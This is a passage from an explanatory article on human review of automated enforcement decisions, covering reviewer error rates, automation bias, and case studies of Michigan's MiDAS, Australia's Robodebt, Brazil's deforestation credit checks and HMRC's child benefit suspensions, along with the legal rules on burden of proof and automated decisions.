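| 50% | 50 | 450 | 125 | Leave alone |
| 70% | 70 | 270 | 91 | Leave alone |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 74 | Defer |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 57 | Defer |
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 43 | Fine |

Nearly all the change at the lower end of the range comes from false positives the reviewer confirms. If the reviewer missed 10% of violations but never confirmed a false positive, the range would start at 0.33. At a score of 50%, half the people are innocent, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms one in five of them does more harm than leaving everybody alone. If the reviewer confirmed more than about 57% of false positives, deferral would not have the lowest expected loss at any score.

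The upper end looks nearly unchanged, but fining and reviewing have similar costs there. Take 1,000 people with a score of 95%, of whom 50 are innocent. Fining them all costs 45,000. Reviewing them all spares 40 of the innocent people but costs 48,500, including the cost of the 95 violations that the reviewer misses. If a wrongful fine cost 990 instead of 900, reviewing would cost less than fining. Few authorities know the harm of a wrongful fine to within 10%, so an authority in doubt should not reject a review over such a small difference.

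An authority therefore has to measure the reviewer's error rate and include it in the calculation. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, points out that many evaluations of deferral assume a perfect reviewer. In its simulations of reviewers with different accuracy, a policy that allowed for their mistakes had lower costs but could not make up for a poor reviewer. The deferral system was also worth having only when misses had a high cost. At 5 units per miss, its cost was slightly higher than that of full automation (0.275 against 0.268), and at 100 units per miss, it was 78% lower.

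An authority could measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding cases with known answers to their queue. If a reviewer confirmed 20 of 100 known false positives, the true rate at which they confirm false positives would probably lie between 13% and 29%.

### Choosing cases when reviewers are scarce

When reviewers can't see every case in the range, the authority has to choose which ones to defer. A review is worth most where the authority is closest to being undecided between its other options, so deferring the highest scores is a bad choice. With the reviewer above, deferring a case at 98% costs 25 more than fining, while deferring one at 90% saves 33.

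According to two 2026 studies, a reviewer's knowledge that the software lacks helps only if it would change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* ranked cases by how much review was expected to improve the decision, and tested this ranking when reviewers could see only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of cases. At every level it did better on average than both learning-to-defer methods it was compared with, though its lead over one was much smaller. *Risk Is Not Review Value* ranked language model outputs and found a more modest benefit. Ranking by the value of a review nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of outputs. It did better on another measure, but that measure depended on the benchmark's own assumptions about which errors reviewers could fix.

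Reviewers also differ in skill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* argues that a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything should see only the hardest cases, whereas existing methods would send that analyst every case. Suppose an experienced analyst wrongly confirms 5% of easy false positives and 10% of hard ones, a new analyst wrongly confirms 10% and 50%, and each can review 100 cases. Together they wrongly confirm 55 cases if the experienced analyst takes 100 easy false positives and the new one takes 100 hard ones, but only 20 if they swap.

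Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a method that predicts how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each case. It learns this from records in which only one analyst judged each case. It then assigns cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. They tested it on fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts.

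A fixed workload is still a simplification, because the queue in a real office changes daily. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the burden of deferral depend on how busy the reviewers are, and its software learns from their answers as they arrive. The software receives answers only for the cases it deferred, so it learns nothing new about the rest.

### How often people catch a false positive

The reviewer in the example catches 80% of false positives at every score. In practice, the rate probably falls as scores rise, because high-scoring false positives tend to look the most like violations. A 2026 study of face recognition measured this effect.

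In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,290 good-quality photographs of 2,087 people using four commercial face recognition programs. Each program scores how similar two faces are and declares a match above a chosen threshold. The researchers picked pairs of different people whose scores fell into three bands. A program would wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people with its threshold at the bottom of the lowest band, and one in a million with it at the top of the highest.

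The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs of faces chosen using one program's scores, nine of different people and three of the same person, and rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They had no time limit and did not know what the program had decided. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

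The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches as the same person in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, so the share they caught fell from about 91% to 79%. The paper's discussion states that detection dropped by more than half, but by its own figures, wrong acceptances more than doubled, which is a less alarming result. The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches.

A stricter threshold is still better for innocent people overall. In a million comparisons of different people, a program set to a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and at the lowest band's rate the volunteers would accept about 85 of them. Set to one in 100,000, it produces 10, and they would accept about two. But the volunteers catch a smaller share of the false matches at the stricter setting, so their confirmation adds less assurance there.

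In the highest band, volunteers confirmed 21% of false positives and missed 33% of violations. At those rates, the range worth deferring in the cost example would shrink further, to about 0.86–0.92. Trained staff would probably do better, and typical false matches should be easier to spot, because the researchers chose the highest-scoring ones in each band. But real photographs are often worse than the ones they used. Volunteers also accepted false matches from some programs nearly twice as often as from others of similar accuracy. A city buying a detector could test both how many mistakes it makes and whether its own staff can spot them.

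Edakoth and colleagues hid the program's decisions from the volunteers to avoid influencing them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over one's own evidence, or to stop looking for what the computer has not flagged. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

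Most enforcement reviewers work like the group with the aid. A code officer in Dallas, for example, opens a photograph because the software has already flagged it. An authority could hide the software's reasons until the reviewer has written down an opinion, but the reviewer would still know that the software had flagged the case. Mixing in unflagged photographs would remove that clue but add work. Earlier studies that Edakoth and colleagues cite also found the opposite mistake, with reviewers overruling programs that were right.

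Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms and public policy, criticised the habit of adding a human reviewer to fix these problems. In 2022 he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) summarises the survey as showing that such oversight often fails to provide meaningful control, and that the reviewer may legitimise the system's output instead of correcting it. Green proposed that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that people can do the oversight it promises. This would be a demanding test, since most of the agencies described so far have published no error rate for their reviewers.

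Reviewers can still be useful despite his criticism. The French officials who discarded about 96% of the false swimming pools had a simple visual task that a person could still do better than the software. Reviewers are much less likely to help if the rule behind the flag is wrong, or if the evidence they need isn't on the screen.

#### An assumed 80%

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of the benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal records of real errors to simulate ways for staff to check claims before payment.

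One method ranks households by their risk of error, and reviewers then search the riskiest files. Another has a language model compare the documents in each file and flag specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood estimated that ranking by risk alone would cost about seven times as much as combining the two, but no state ran the flagging system. He assumed that the model would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be real errors, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them. For searches without a flag, he assumed that reviewers would have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in each part of the file.

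These assumptions explain much of the result. A flag takes five minutes to check and leads to a correction 64% of the time, so each correction takes about eight minutes. A search takes 10 minutes for each part of the file. If one part in three contained an error, each correction would take 60 minutes. The advantage persisted when Chohlas-Wood varied his assumptions widely, so it probably doesn't depend on reviewers fixing exactly 80%. The simulation is weaker evidence about harm to households, because a simulated false flag only takes up five minutes of staff time, whereas a real reviewer might also cut a correct benefit.

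### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers a rare comparison between decisions that software made alone and decisions that involved staff. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), the agency laid off a third of its staff at the same time, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

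According to a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants declared. When it found a discrepancy, it issued a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper.

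If a claimant didn't answer in time, the default finding was that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The agency had given MiDAS fixed rules, which it called logic trees, that could not establish what a claimant had intended.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. According to Gilman, MiDAS looked for discrepancies up to six years back, so it posted questions to the online accounts of people who had long since stopped claiming benefits. She writes that the agency sent no emails or letters telling them to look. By the court's account, some claimants did receive an email alert, but it didn't indicate that the message was important, and the agency sent other questionnaires to old addresses. The form also didn't warn that failing to respond would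 lead to a finding of fraud, although the agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended making clear that it was not voluntary.

The rule for detecting unreported wages was faulty too. Employers reported wages by quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have hidden $500 a week while claiming, even if she had reported everything correctly. Khadija Cole, one of the claimants in the lawsuit, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

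After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after that. If they didn't pay, MiDAS arranged for the tax authorities to hand over their refunds, and the agency then took money from their wages. Gilman reports that yearly penalty collections rose from $3 million to $69 million. She says in one place that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, and in another that more than 11,000 did.

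#### With staff and without

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, covers only the first batch of cases. The state re-examined 22,427 findings that, according to the Associated Press (2017), the computer had made alone. It confirmed fraud in 1,462 of them, Bridge Michigan reported, leaving 93.5% unconfirmed.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017) gave the complete count, which covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. An earlier release from the agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave interim results for the cases with staff involvement.

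| Findings re-examined | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, complete count | 40,195 | 85% |
| With staff involvement, interim count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| With staff involvement, complete count | 22,589 | 44% |

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings overall, or 70%. If the complete count includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automated findings, a lower rate than in the first batch.

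Findings that involved staff were therefore wrong about half as often as fully automated ones. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency didn't assign cases at random, and the ones investigators handled may have had stronger evidence from the start. An error rate of 44% is also very high for accusations of fraud.

When most flags are false, even careful reviewers let through many errors, so the investigators were not necessarily bad at spotting them. Suppose they received flags of the same quality as the automated findings, so that only 15 of every 100 were real fraud. If they missed 10% of the fraud and confirmed one in eight of the false flags, they would confirm about 13.5 real cases and 10.6 false ones, and 44% of their findings would be wrong.

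The reasons for the reversals suggest that staff were following a flawed method, which is a worse problem than carelessness. In 72% of the reversed cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. In another 15%, it reversed the finding after reaching the claimant and learning something new. The court found that staff had applied the same logic trees as the software, so their review repeated the error. CSG had proposed that examiners who disagreed with the system's recommendation should need a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing the easiest way to close a case. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

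It was sometimes unclear whether a person had made the decision. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But in the system's log, the final steps were labeled "batch", meaning automatic processing, and took several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, which makes the fraud findings false positives. Where wages had been averaged, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so some findings were reversed for lack of proof.

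Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, said he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The next month, the US Department of Labor told it that a finding of fraud "may not be made by an automated system". The agency's director disputed that reading of the rules.

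The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) then barred fraud findings based "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee must "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional. An employee who has to follow a logic tree would not meet this test, because the determination would not be independent. The act also stopped the agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce a claimant's weekly benefit.

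### Cameras with more than one filter

Traffic cameras produce so many pictures that authorities often use several stages of filtering. In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph drivers to detect mobile phones and unfastened seat belts. Software discards the pictures in which it finds no offence, people check the rest, and the state's revenue office decides whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office reported that the cameras assessed about 208 million vehicles in 2024, leading to about 114,000 fines, or roughly one for every 1,800 vehicles.

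Filtering the pictures with software first makes human review practical, because people could never look at all 208 million. But no person reviews the drivers whom the software wrongly clears. The low share of pictures that led to fines reflects how many the filters removed and does not measure how many of the fines were correct.

A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the software flags 1,000 lawful drivers, some of them holding a wallet that looks like a phone. If two reviewers each confirm 20% of false positives independently, 200 drivers remain after the first review and 40 after the second. If the same ambiguous pictures fool both reviewers, up to 200 remain after the second. Requiring both to confirm also means missing more real offences. If each reviewer independently misses 10%, together they miss 19%.

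New York's bus cameras, which film vehicles that block bus lanes and stops, had a different kind of error. Staff at the city's Department of Transportation check the evidence before a ticket goes out, but in 2024 drivers still received about 3,800 mistaken tickets, some for legally parked cars. Even when the film is clear, a reviewer who only watches it can confirm that the car was there and still be wrong about the offence. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to check the parking rules for that kerb in a source other than the one the software used.

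### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fine or a stopped benefit would normally have such effects. The important exception for public authorities is that national law can authorise these decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

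Having a clerk approve each result may not be enough for an authority to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the customer drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score may be making automated decisions even though a person signs each letter. It is unclear how often staff must depart from the score for their decisions not to count as automated.

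The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and Article 14 requires these systems to be designed for effective human oversight, as Nowak (2026) notes in *AllotNet*. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

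The Act would miss some of the systems described here. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which fairly describes MiDAS, a system the Michigan court called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The Act also does not treat the administrative work of tax offices as law enforcement, so the French pool detector is probably outside the high-risk category. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any kind of automated processing of personal data, so it does not have these gaps.

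Britain has loosened its version of that article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by automated means if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the decision, and gives them access to a human reviewer. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and an organisation assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result.

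The British safeguards mostly apply after the decision, and the claimant has to invoke them. In Michigan, the agency accused people who had moved or stopped checking their accounts, and many of them did not learn of the finding until the agency took their tax refund. A right to request a human reviewer would have come too late for them, but a requirement that a reviewer examine the facts before the decision would have applied whether or not they opened the agency's letter.

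## The burden of proof when evidence is inconclusive

Michigan's unemployment agency treated silence as an admission of fraud, so when the file held no evidence either way, the claimant lost. Every enforcement system needs a rule for deciding doubtful cases. People choose that rule, though authorities often describe the result as simply what happens when a citizen fails to respond.

### Producing evidence and losing without it

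The phrase "burden of proof" covers two things that an authority can assign separately. In 1898 the American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer distinguished the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing if the matter is still in doubt once all the evidence is in. For example, a benefits office can require a claimant to send her payslips and still pay her if they turn out to be ambiguous. She then has the duty to produce evidence, while the office bears the risk of losing.

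The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be, and it determines how much it matters who bears the burden of proof. Let p be the probability that someone broke the rule and s the standard. If the authority must prove a violation, the citizen loses when p is above s. If the citizen must prove compliance to the same standard, she loses when 1 − p is below s, or equivalently when p is above 1 − s.

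| Standard of proof | Citizen loses above this probability if the authority must prove a violation | Citizen loses above this probability if she must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

Moving the burden of proof changes the result only in exact ties under the ordinary civil standard, but in many more cases under a demanding one. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 40% probability of having broken a rule, and nobody can find more evidence. If the authority must be 90% sure of a violation, it penalises nobody and about 400 violators escape. If each citizen must instead make the authority 90% sure of her innocence, it penalises all 1,000, including about 600 who did nothing wrong. The second rule penalises anyone with more than a 10% probability of having broken the rule. Under the cost formula, that threshold is right only if missing a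 violation is nine times as bad as penalising an innocent person. Few officials would defend that ratio openly, but an agency can apply it in practice by requiring four documents and rejecting people who supply only three.

### The case for asking the citizen

The argument for putting the burden on the citizen usually runs like this:

1. The citizen holds the records that would settle the matter.
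2. The citizen declared the facts, so she should be able to support them.
3. A mass programme checks too many cases to investigate each one.
4. Therefore the citizen should produce the evidence, and lose if it is missing.

Taxpayers often have better records of their income than the tax office does. A self-employed plumber, for example, knows what customers paid him, while the tax office can only guess. American courts therefore generally expect a taxpayer to show that an assessment is wrong. But Congress limited this rule for reports from third parties, such as employers, which automated matching relies on. If a case rests on such a report, and the taxpayer has cooperated and reasonably disputes it in court, the tax authority must produce further evidence of its own.

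A citizen who signs a declaration is answerable for what it says, but the signed declaration is also evidence that its contents are true. A mismatch with another database is a good reason to ask her about it, though it doesn't show which record is wrong.

A mass programme can't investigate everyone, but the agency chooses how many flags to pursue, so its shortage of investigators is partly its own doing. An office that can examine 500 cases a week but opens 5,000 is choosing to leave the remaining investigative work to citizens.

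Even if all three premises are true, they support only a duty to produce evidence. The conclusion that the citizen should lose when the evidence is missing requires another premise, such as that people who fail to produce evidence are usually guilty or that a wrong result is easy to reverse.

British speed cameras are probably the best case for putting a burden on the citizen. The photograph identifies the car but often not the driver, and the registered keeper usually knows who was driving. Under section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, the police can require the keeper to name the driver, which means answering a short question about a recent journey. A keeper who doesn't answer commits a separate offence but is not presumed to have been speeding, and he has a defence if he could not with reasonable diligence have found out who was driving. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this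 arrangement in 2007.

### Robodebt's missing payslips

Australia's Department of Human Services asked people a much harder question under the programme popularly known as Robodebt, which it ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Its software compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that recipients had declared each fortnight. When the totals didn't match, the department wrote to the recipient and asked her to confirm or correct the figures, sometimes from years earlier. If she didn't answer, or couldn't find payslips or bank statements, the software divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

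In a simplified example of what went wrong, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full $500 in each of the other 13. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Based on that average, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, or $450, each fortnight. The software calculates that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight and owes 13 × $450, or $5,850. In many cases the department also added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

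Averaging tended to overstate debts because it moved income from the fortnights when a person was working into the fortnights when she was claiming, and people mostly claim benefits when they earn less than usual. It could also understate them. A man who hid $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, and earned nothing in the others, would have been overpaid $5,850, but averaging would give a debt of only $2,600. The method worked only for people whose income hardly varied, and they were the least likely to be moving on and off benefits.

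Before Robodebt, the department's staff mostly used the tax data to choose cases to investigate. If the recipient couldn't help, staff could use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Robodebt largely dropped that step. Interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak in 2016, which was possible because recipients were now doing the investigating. Many no longer had the payslips, and some of their employers had closed.

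Deanna Amato, who had received a student benefit, challenged her debt of about $2,750 in the Federal Court after the department took her tax refund. When the department then obtained her actual pay records, the debt came to $1.48. In November 2019 the court declared that the demand had not been valid, because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the money. The government consented to the declaration, so the court did not have to decide between competing arguments. The declaration was still incompatible with the scheme's reasoning, because the law allowed the department to claim a debt only if one existed, and a recipient's failure to disprove an income average was not evidence of a debt.

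In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, had already ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal and continued the scheme. Justice Bernard Murphy, approving the settlement of a class action in 2021, called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security.

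The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and wrote that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the legislation, but that the proposal put to Cabinet left out the need to change the law. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

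Some recipients had been overpaid, and the state can't check payslips for every mismatch, but neither fact makes averaging accurate. The department could have pursued only the larger mismatches and asked the employers about those.

### Deforestation checks on Brazilian farm loans

Brazil has placed a burden on farmers for a more defensible purpose. Since 1 April 2026, banks have had to check whether a large rural property has lost native vegetation since 31 July 2019 before granting it rural credit, the regulated and partly subsidised lending on which much of Brazilian farming depends. They consult a list from the environment ministry, which overlays PRODES, the satellite record of deforestation kept by the space research institute, Inpe, on the rural environmental register, in which owners declare the boundaries of their land.

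The rule first applied to properties larger than four "fiscal modules", which is between 20 and 440 hectares depending on the municipality. A property goes on the list if the cleared area exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 hectares in the Cerrado savanna or the Pantanal wetland, or 2 hectares in the Atlantic Forest, the Pampa grassland or the dry Caatinga. If a property spans more than one biome, the highest limit applies. Properties whose registration is suspended or cancelled are listed for any clearing at all.

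These limits are based on the size of a clearing, not how likely it is to be illegal. *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (Ministério da Fazenda, 2025), the finance ministry's proposal for the current version of the rule, explained that 6.25 hectares was the smallest area that PRODES was originally designed to detect in the Amazon. A doubtful clearing of seven hectares there puts a farm on the list, while an obviously illegal one of six hectares doesn't unless an environmental embargo is already in force.

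The *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* for the list, from the environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima), states that an overlap between a PRODES clearing and a registered property does not in itself create a presumption of illegality. Whether the clearing was lawful depends on permits and other legal circumstances that the overlay does not cover. The lending rule nevertheless requires a farmer on the list to produce documents showing that the clearing was legal before the bank may lend. A farmer who can't do so is denied the loan without having been found guilty of anything. In Thayer's terms, the farmer bears both the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing.

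#### Proving that nothing happened

Brazil's national farm confederation, the CNA, calls this a reversal of the burden of proof. On the day the rule took effect, Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026), in *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026*, described farmers who had lost access to credit or insurance because of mistaken flags. One had removed an old orchard, and others had prepared fallow land for planting or replaced eucalyptus with coffee. The confederation represents farmers who would gain from a weaker rule, and it didn't count such cases, but satellite monitoring could plausibly cause these mistakes.

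Mistaken deforestation flags are hard to rebut. A farmer who cleared native forest can show the bank a clearing permit or a signed agreement with the authorities to come into compliance. A farmer who dug up an orchard needed no permit, so he has no such document and must prove there was no forest. The confederation advises farmers to obtain a technical report showing that PRODES misread the land use or that the flagged area belongs to another property. Anyone who disputes the satellite data must complain to Inpe, because the environment ministry combines the data but does not correct it.

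Small errors in registered boundaries could put a farmer over the limit. If a boundary runs for two kilometres beside a neighbour's clearing and is misplaced by 30 metres, the width of one pixel in the satellite images used for the Amazon, the overlap would be six hectares, which exceeds the limit in every biome except the Amazon. According to Goulart and colleagues, the authorities have analysed and validated only 7.2% of the registrations.

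The government also holds much of the evidence it demands. State environmental agencies issue many of the clearing permits, but the researchers who estimated the rule's effects had no complete national database of them. They checked for permits in the records of the federal agency Ibama, which the Ministério da Fazenda acknowledged did not include every permit the states had issued. A farmer may therefore have to prove to a bank that a state agency gave him a permit that is missing from federal records.

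#### The case for the rule

The rule's defenders can fairly answer that it sets a condition for a loan and doesn't punish anybody. The Ministério da Fazenda cited laws that make environmental protection one of the aims of farm policy and rural credit. Someone applying for new public support has less reason to object to proving eligibility than someone from whom the state is taking something back. Farmers can also look up their property before applying, gather documents and challenge errors in advance, which Robodebt's recipients could not do.

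The confederation's figure of 7.2% also supports the defenders. The confederation argues that, under the Forest Code, only a formal embargo can lawfully restrict credit, because an embargo follows an investigation in which the farmer can defend himself. But if the authorities have validated so few registrations, they would probably take many years to investigate every illegal clearing, and meanwhile public credit would finance the farms responsible. The dispute is largely about whether, while its records are incomplete, the country should risk denying credit to farmers who obeyed the law or lending to those who broke it.

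A bank can approve in December a loan it wrongly held up in September, but by then a farmer who needed the money to plant has missed the season. Instead of holding up the loan, the overlay could trigger an enquiry in which the authority searches the state permits, with the loan going ahead if nobody answers by a fixed date. This would let some illegal clearing through, but it would also give the agencies a reason to connect their databases.

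The government has made concessions. It first planned to apply the check to all properties from 2 January 2026, then postponed it to April for the larger ones and to 4 January 2027 for the rest. The ministry also leaves agrarian reform settlements and the lands of traditional communities off its list, because it considers them comparable to family farms. The confederation wants further changes and supports two bills in Congress, one that would suspend the PRODES provisions and another that would tie the environmental conditions for credit to those in the Forest Code.

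The extension to properties below four fiscal modules in January will change the balance of errors. In the estimate that the Ministério da Fazenda cited, these properties made up 85% of those potentially barred from credit but accounted for 33% of the cleared area. A flagged large property therefore had, on average, about 11 times as much cleared land as a flagged small one. If rebutting a flag takes the same effort for both, the extension will require nearly six times as much paperwork as the rule for larger properties, while covering half as much deforestation. Small farmers are also the least able to pay for a technical report.

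### Child benefit and the missing return flight

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the first award HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after the family has emigrated. HMRC therefore began checking its claimants against the Home Office's travel records, as described in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

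The records were mostly details that airlines collect before departure, and they include people who booked and never flew. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that one flagged family had a child who suffered a seizure at the departure gate. In 2025 HMRC used only flight records, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

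In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax (PAYE) records and excluded claimants who showed signs of still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence, and 61% turned out to be ineligible. HMRC took this rate as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments before asking for evidence. But the same rate means that about 1,400 eligible families had their payments stopped.

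The first full rollout, from August to October 2025, went much worse. The experienced staff were not available, and HMRC judged the PAYE check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The Home Office search also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, which nobody at HMRC had planned or at first noticed. The search sometimes flagged parents for an absence before their child was born. For flights to most European destinations, claimants received a 14-page form with 73 questions about themselves and their partners, and had a month to answer.

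HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, then stopped opening cases at the end of October as calls and press reports mounted. It restored 5,327 payments after a simplified PAYE check. It apologised, gave people four more weeks, and let them confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in Britain.

#### How many were wrong

Published error counts differ considerably. The National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants were suspended without warning. That apparently excludes people cleared by the PAYE check, whose payments HMRC had also stopped. The latest figures are in Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible,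 with about 100 cases open. About 61% of the decided flags were therefore false positives. Judged by these outcomes, a suspended family was more likely than not to be entitled to its money, so the flags failed even the ordinary civil standard of proof.

In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 flagged claimants (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly out of Dublin or return through it, and nothing records them crossing the land border.

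The 61% is not exact either, because HMRC changed the standard of proof halfway through. The National Audit Office thought that accepting a telephone call had probably made it easier for people to confirm their eligibility, and HMRC considered its simplified PAYE check more generous than the pilot's. Some of the 14,400 may have left the country and told HMRC they had not.

The 9,300 findings of ineligibility are probably more doubtful. In January 2026 Marks told MPs that the enquiries still open were those where the customer had not responded to anything and "is deemed to have left the country" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). His later letter shows that HMRC had found only about 1,000 claimants ineligible by the end of December and about 9,600 by the end of February. HMRC decided against the claimant in roughly nine in ten of the cases it closed in those two months. Most of the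 findings of ineligibility therefore seem to rest on claimants' failure to respond. The number has since fallen by about 300, as people asked HMRC to reconsider and supplied evidence.

#### Asking first

HMRC relaunched the programme in March 2026 with a different default outcome. Claimants now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends payments, and those who don't answer have another month before it decides. Staff check PAYE records first. HMRC has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data, removed Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, and cut the number of documents it asks for from four to two. The first form has 15 questions, and people answer only those that apply to them.

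By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. It's too early to compare that share with the 39% from the first rollout. In the first rollout, the share of closed cases that went against the claimant rose from 8% in November 2025 to 41% in February 2026, because cases where the claimant didn't reply took longest to close.

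Continuing payments for an extra month costs little. At £27.05 a week for one child, four more weeks for the 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout would have cost about £1 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC said the exercise saved. Suspending the 14,400 eligible claimants for four weeks withheld about £1.6 million from families who were entitled to it. HMRC paid them back, but too late to help with that month's groceries. Money paid to someone abroad may be harder to recover, but even if HMRC recovered none of it, the extra month would cost less than 2% of the savings.

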